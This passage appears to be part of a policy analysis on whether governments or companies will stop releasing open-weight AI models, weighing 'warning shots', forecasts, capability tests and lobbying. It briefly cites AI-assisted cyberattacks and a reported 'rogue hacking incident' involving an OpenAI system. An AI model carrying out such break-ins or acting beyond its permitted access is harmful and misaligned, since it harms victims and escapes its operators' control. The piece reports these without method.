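Stopping releases everywhere would be harder than stopping them in one country. Suppose the 0.6 for the biological attack applies to a single government, and that China, the United States and France decide independently. The chance that all three act is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, and the result falls from 21 to 7.6 per cent. Governments influence one another, so the true figure is probably in between.

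### Do warning shots change policy?

In debates about AI, a "warning shot" is an alarming event that leads people to act before something worse happens. Some people are confident that one would end open releases. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), the Astral Codex Ten blogger is neutral about open weights but doubts they can last. The blogger expects criminals to do billions of dollars' worth of damage with open models, after which everyone will panic and ban them.

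The blogger thinks even a biological attack that did very little harm would have the same effect. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so small attacks should come first. Once somebody has used AI to help kill two people with anthrax, the blogger writes, "the government will go into panic mode and ban everything". The blogger therefore thinks campaigning for a ban now would waste political influence on something that will happen anyway.

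The blogger admits a weakness in this argument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no attack during the period when AI would make one only slightly deadlier. The first AI-assisted attack could then be a catastrophe.

Past poisonings are another reason for doubt. After the Tylenol murders and the anthrax letters, the US government tightened controls but did not ban capsules or research on pathogens. The prediction about hacking has been only partly tested. Attackers have used open-weight models against banks and other organisations since August and no ban has followed, but the known damage is far below billions of dollars.

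*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay by supporters of halting the development of more powerful AI, makes the case for scepticism. It lists eight conditions for a successful warning shot. The event must be likely, early enough to act on, shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must also blame AI for it and turn against AI as a result, and a suitable policy must be ready.

A pandemic would be hard to blame on an AI model and might not cause a backlash against AI. Even if the attacker had used a closed model, the provider might have deleted the conversations, failed to recognise them as dangerous or preferred to hide them. Doctors would also use AI to fight the disease, so the public might want more AI. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic.

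An attack on infrastructure would be easier to blame on AI because hackers now use it widely. But people may get used to such attacks if they gradually become more frequent, and companies may respond by buying AI for defence. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* concludes that, quite plausibly, "there will simply be no warning shot which generates an appropriate response".

That conclusion is about halting all frontier AI, a far bigger step than ending open releases. A government could restrict open weights and still use closed models to develop vaccines or defend networks, so enthusiasm for AI during a crisis would protect open models less than it would protect AI in general.

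The attention an incident gets may also depend on who reports it. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Digital Spirits, discusses why the break-in at Hugging Face alarmed officials when earlier events had not. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. The case got little coverage.

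The essay's explanation is that leading AI companies had themselves stressed how serious the July incident was, while the details of the Mexican case came from lesser-known security companies. If that is right, misuse of open-weight models may not get much attention, because their developers usually cannot see it and outsiders have to report it.

#### Experts who expect attacks but not a ban

People can agree that an incident is alarming and still disagree about open models. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, quoted two researchers after the Hugging Face break-in. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford thought governments were more likely to restrict open models with advanced hacking skills than to encourage them. Governments would then themselves have to do more to protect organisations, he added, because "disarming people creates an obligation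 to defend them". Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wanted the United States to support open models that could compete with China's, so that defenders would not have to rely on Chinese ones.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also expected more attacks. In *The Defender's Window*, the August post in which he warned about GLM-5.3, he urged organisations to use AI to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers could exploit them, but did not ask governments to restrict such models. As an example, he had ChatGPT check his personal website, where it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and spent an hour fixing them. OpenAI sells the tools he recommended, though he noted that competitors offer similar ones.

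His prediction has partly come true, since the hacker who attacked South Korean banks made some use of GLM-5.3. Saxe wrote in June that highly automated attacks were likely within the year, and he also wanted to focus on getting better AI to defenders rather than on keeping it from attackers. If officials listen to people like Brockman, Lohn and Saxe after a disaster, they may spend more on defence and not restrict open releases.

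### What forecasters expected

Few published forecasts estimate how an incident would affect AI policy. One was made at a 2023 workshop run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Participants gave a 10 per cent chance that the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI by 2025, and a 30 per cent chance if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first.

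On those figures, a catastrophe would triple the chance of limits. But a third of the limits that followed a catastrophe would have come anyway, so it would be a true trigger incident in only about two-thirds of those cases.

The forecast is weak evidence about open weights. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the limits it covered were on training. A disaster counted as a moderate catastrophe if it drew a public statement of concern from one senior official in any of five major powers. Participants also gave a 5 per cent chance that by 2027 the United States would adopt both restrictions on API use and export controls that would make it illegal to publish powerful language models. They gave open developers only a 45 per cent chance of matching GPT-4 by 2027. Open models passed that level well before then, so participants probably imagined a world in which restricting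 them seemed less urgent.

Later forecasts cover restrictions from any cause. In October 2024, Metaculus' *Before 2028, will powerful open-source AI be regulated more tightly* showed a 25 per cent chance that a new American law would treat powerful open models more strictly than closed ones, based on forecasts from ten people.

On 15 July 2026, the day before Kimi K3's launch, the odds on the betting site Polymarket implied a 17 per cent chance that the US would ban an open model during 2026. According to Orrery's *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?* (2026), only a ban on ordinary public access would count, not one limited to government offices. People had traded only about $262 in total, so one small bet could have moved the price. Orrery's *US Government removes public access to a major Chinese AI model* shows 22 per cent for a related question, on which people had bet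 less than $25.

On 12 July, Lambert (2026) wrote in *6 months to live for open models* that the most likely government action was a ban or indefinite delay for any open model clearly stronger than GLM-5.2, and that he expected it within six months. He thought the main cause would be fear of an open model with Mythos's abilities, helped by lobbying from closed developers, and did not think an attack would be necessary.

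GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have since passed the level he described, and the US government has not stopped either one. The six months in his forecast end in mid-January 2027. He may still have been right about what worries officials, since the White House considered restrictions after Kimi K3 came out.

Predictions that China would end open releases have also been wrong so far. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have expected Beijing to force its developers to close their models ever since DeepSeek's success in January 2025. Developers have kept releasing open models. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called in the same speech for openness and for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them, though some people took the remark about openness as a final decision.

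*It is untenable that near future AI scenario models*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, criticizes several well-known AI scenarios for leaving out open models without explaining why they would disappear. It argues that global regulation of open models is unlikely to be quick or easy. This is a fair objection to anyone who assumes that a disaster would end open releases.

### Could open releases end without a trigger incident?

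#### Many small harms

Harm could build up until governments lost patience, without a single decisive event. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 modified models without safeguards on Hugging Face, which is one sign of gradual growth. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face break-in might not lead to regulation by itself, but that American officials had faced several alarms in a short time.

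Years of AI-made abuse images have not ended open releases, which is evidence against this account. People also get used to harms that grow slowly.

As Zhou (2026) describes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, American policy has tightened in small steps, but mostly because of competition with China and alleged copying. Small harms are more likely to matter by making the victims of a later incident look like part of a pattern.

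#### A test result or near miss

There is better evidence that a test could end some open releases before anyone is hurt. Tests have already delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and a demonstration led the US government to restrict two closed models in June.

In August, based on a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its closed model Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). DeepSeek's new conditions could also keep a future model's weights private even if no misuse occurs.

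Tests can also reassure people. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it failed to achieve the most serious kind of attack in any of 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in 20 on average. The article suggests that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. But GLM-5.3, another open model, later achieved it in eight tasks when Japan's institute ran the same benchmark.

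A bad result would probably stop or delay one model, as it did with GLM-5.3, before it stopped open releases in general. Zhang notes that government bodies recognise restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards available, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to do it.

#### Commercial motives

Companies that sell closed models could benefit from a ban even if no one had misused an open one. Lawfare cites a source close to the Trump administration who told Axios that leading AI developers or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. If that is accurate, they tried about four to six times between January 2025 and July 2026, without success.

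Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made an economic argument against open weights in a 17 July post quoted by cloudmagazin (2026). He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because companies have less reason to spend billions on a new model if a free one will soon match it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) questions this claim and argues that the conduct Washington objected to, fraudulent use of APIs and chip smuggling, was separate from the publication of weights.

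Ball's argument does not show that OpenAI wanted a ban, and the company signed the letter defending open weights a week later. Anthropic denies ever seeking a ban.

Other companies have a strong commercial interest in keeping open models available. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging American lawmakers to preserve access to them, partly because they lower the cost of AI (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Because there are large companies on both sides, commercial pressure alone is unlikely to produce a ban.

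Commercial motives are more likely to end open releases one company at a time, because a developer can stop without persuading anyone else. Each departure would leave more customers for the remaining open developers, which would give them a reason to stay open.
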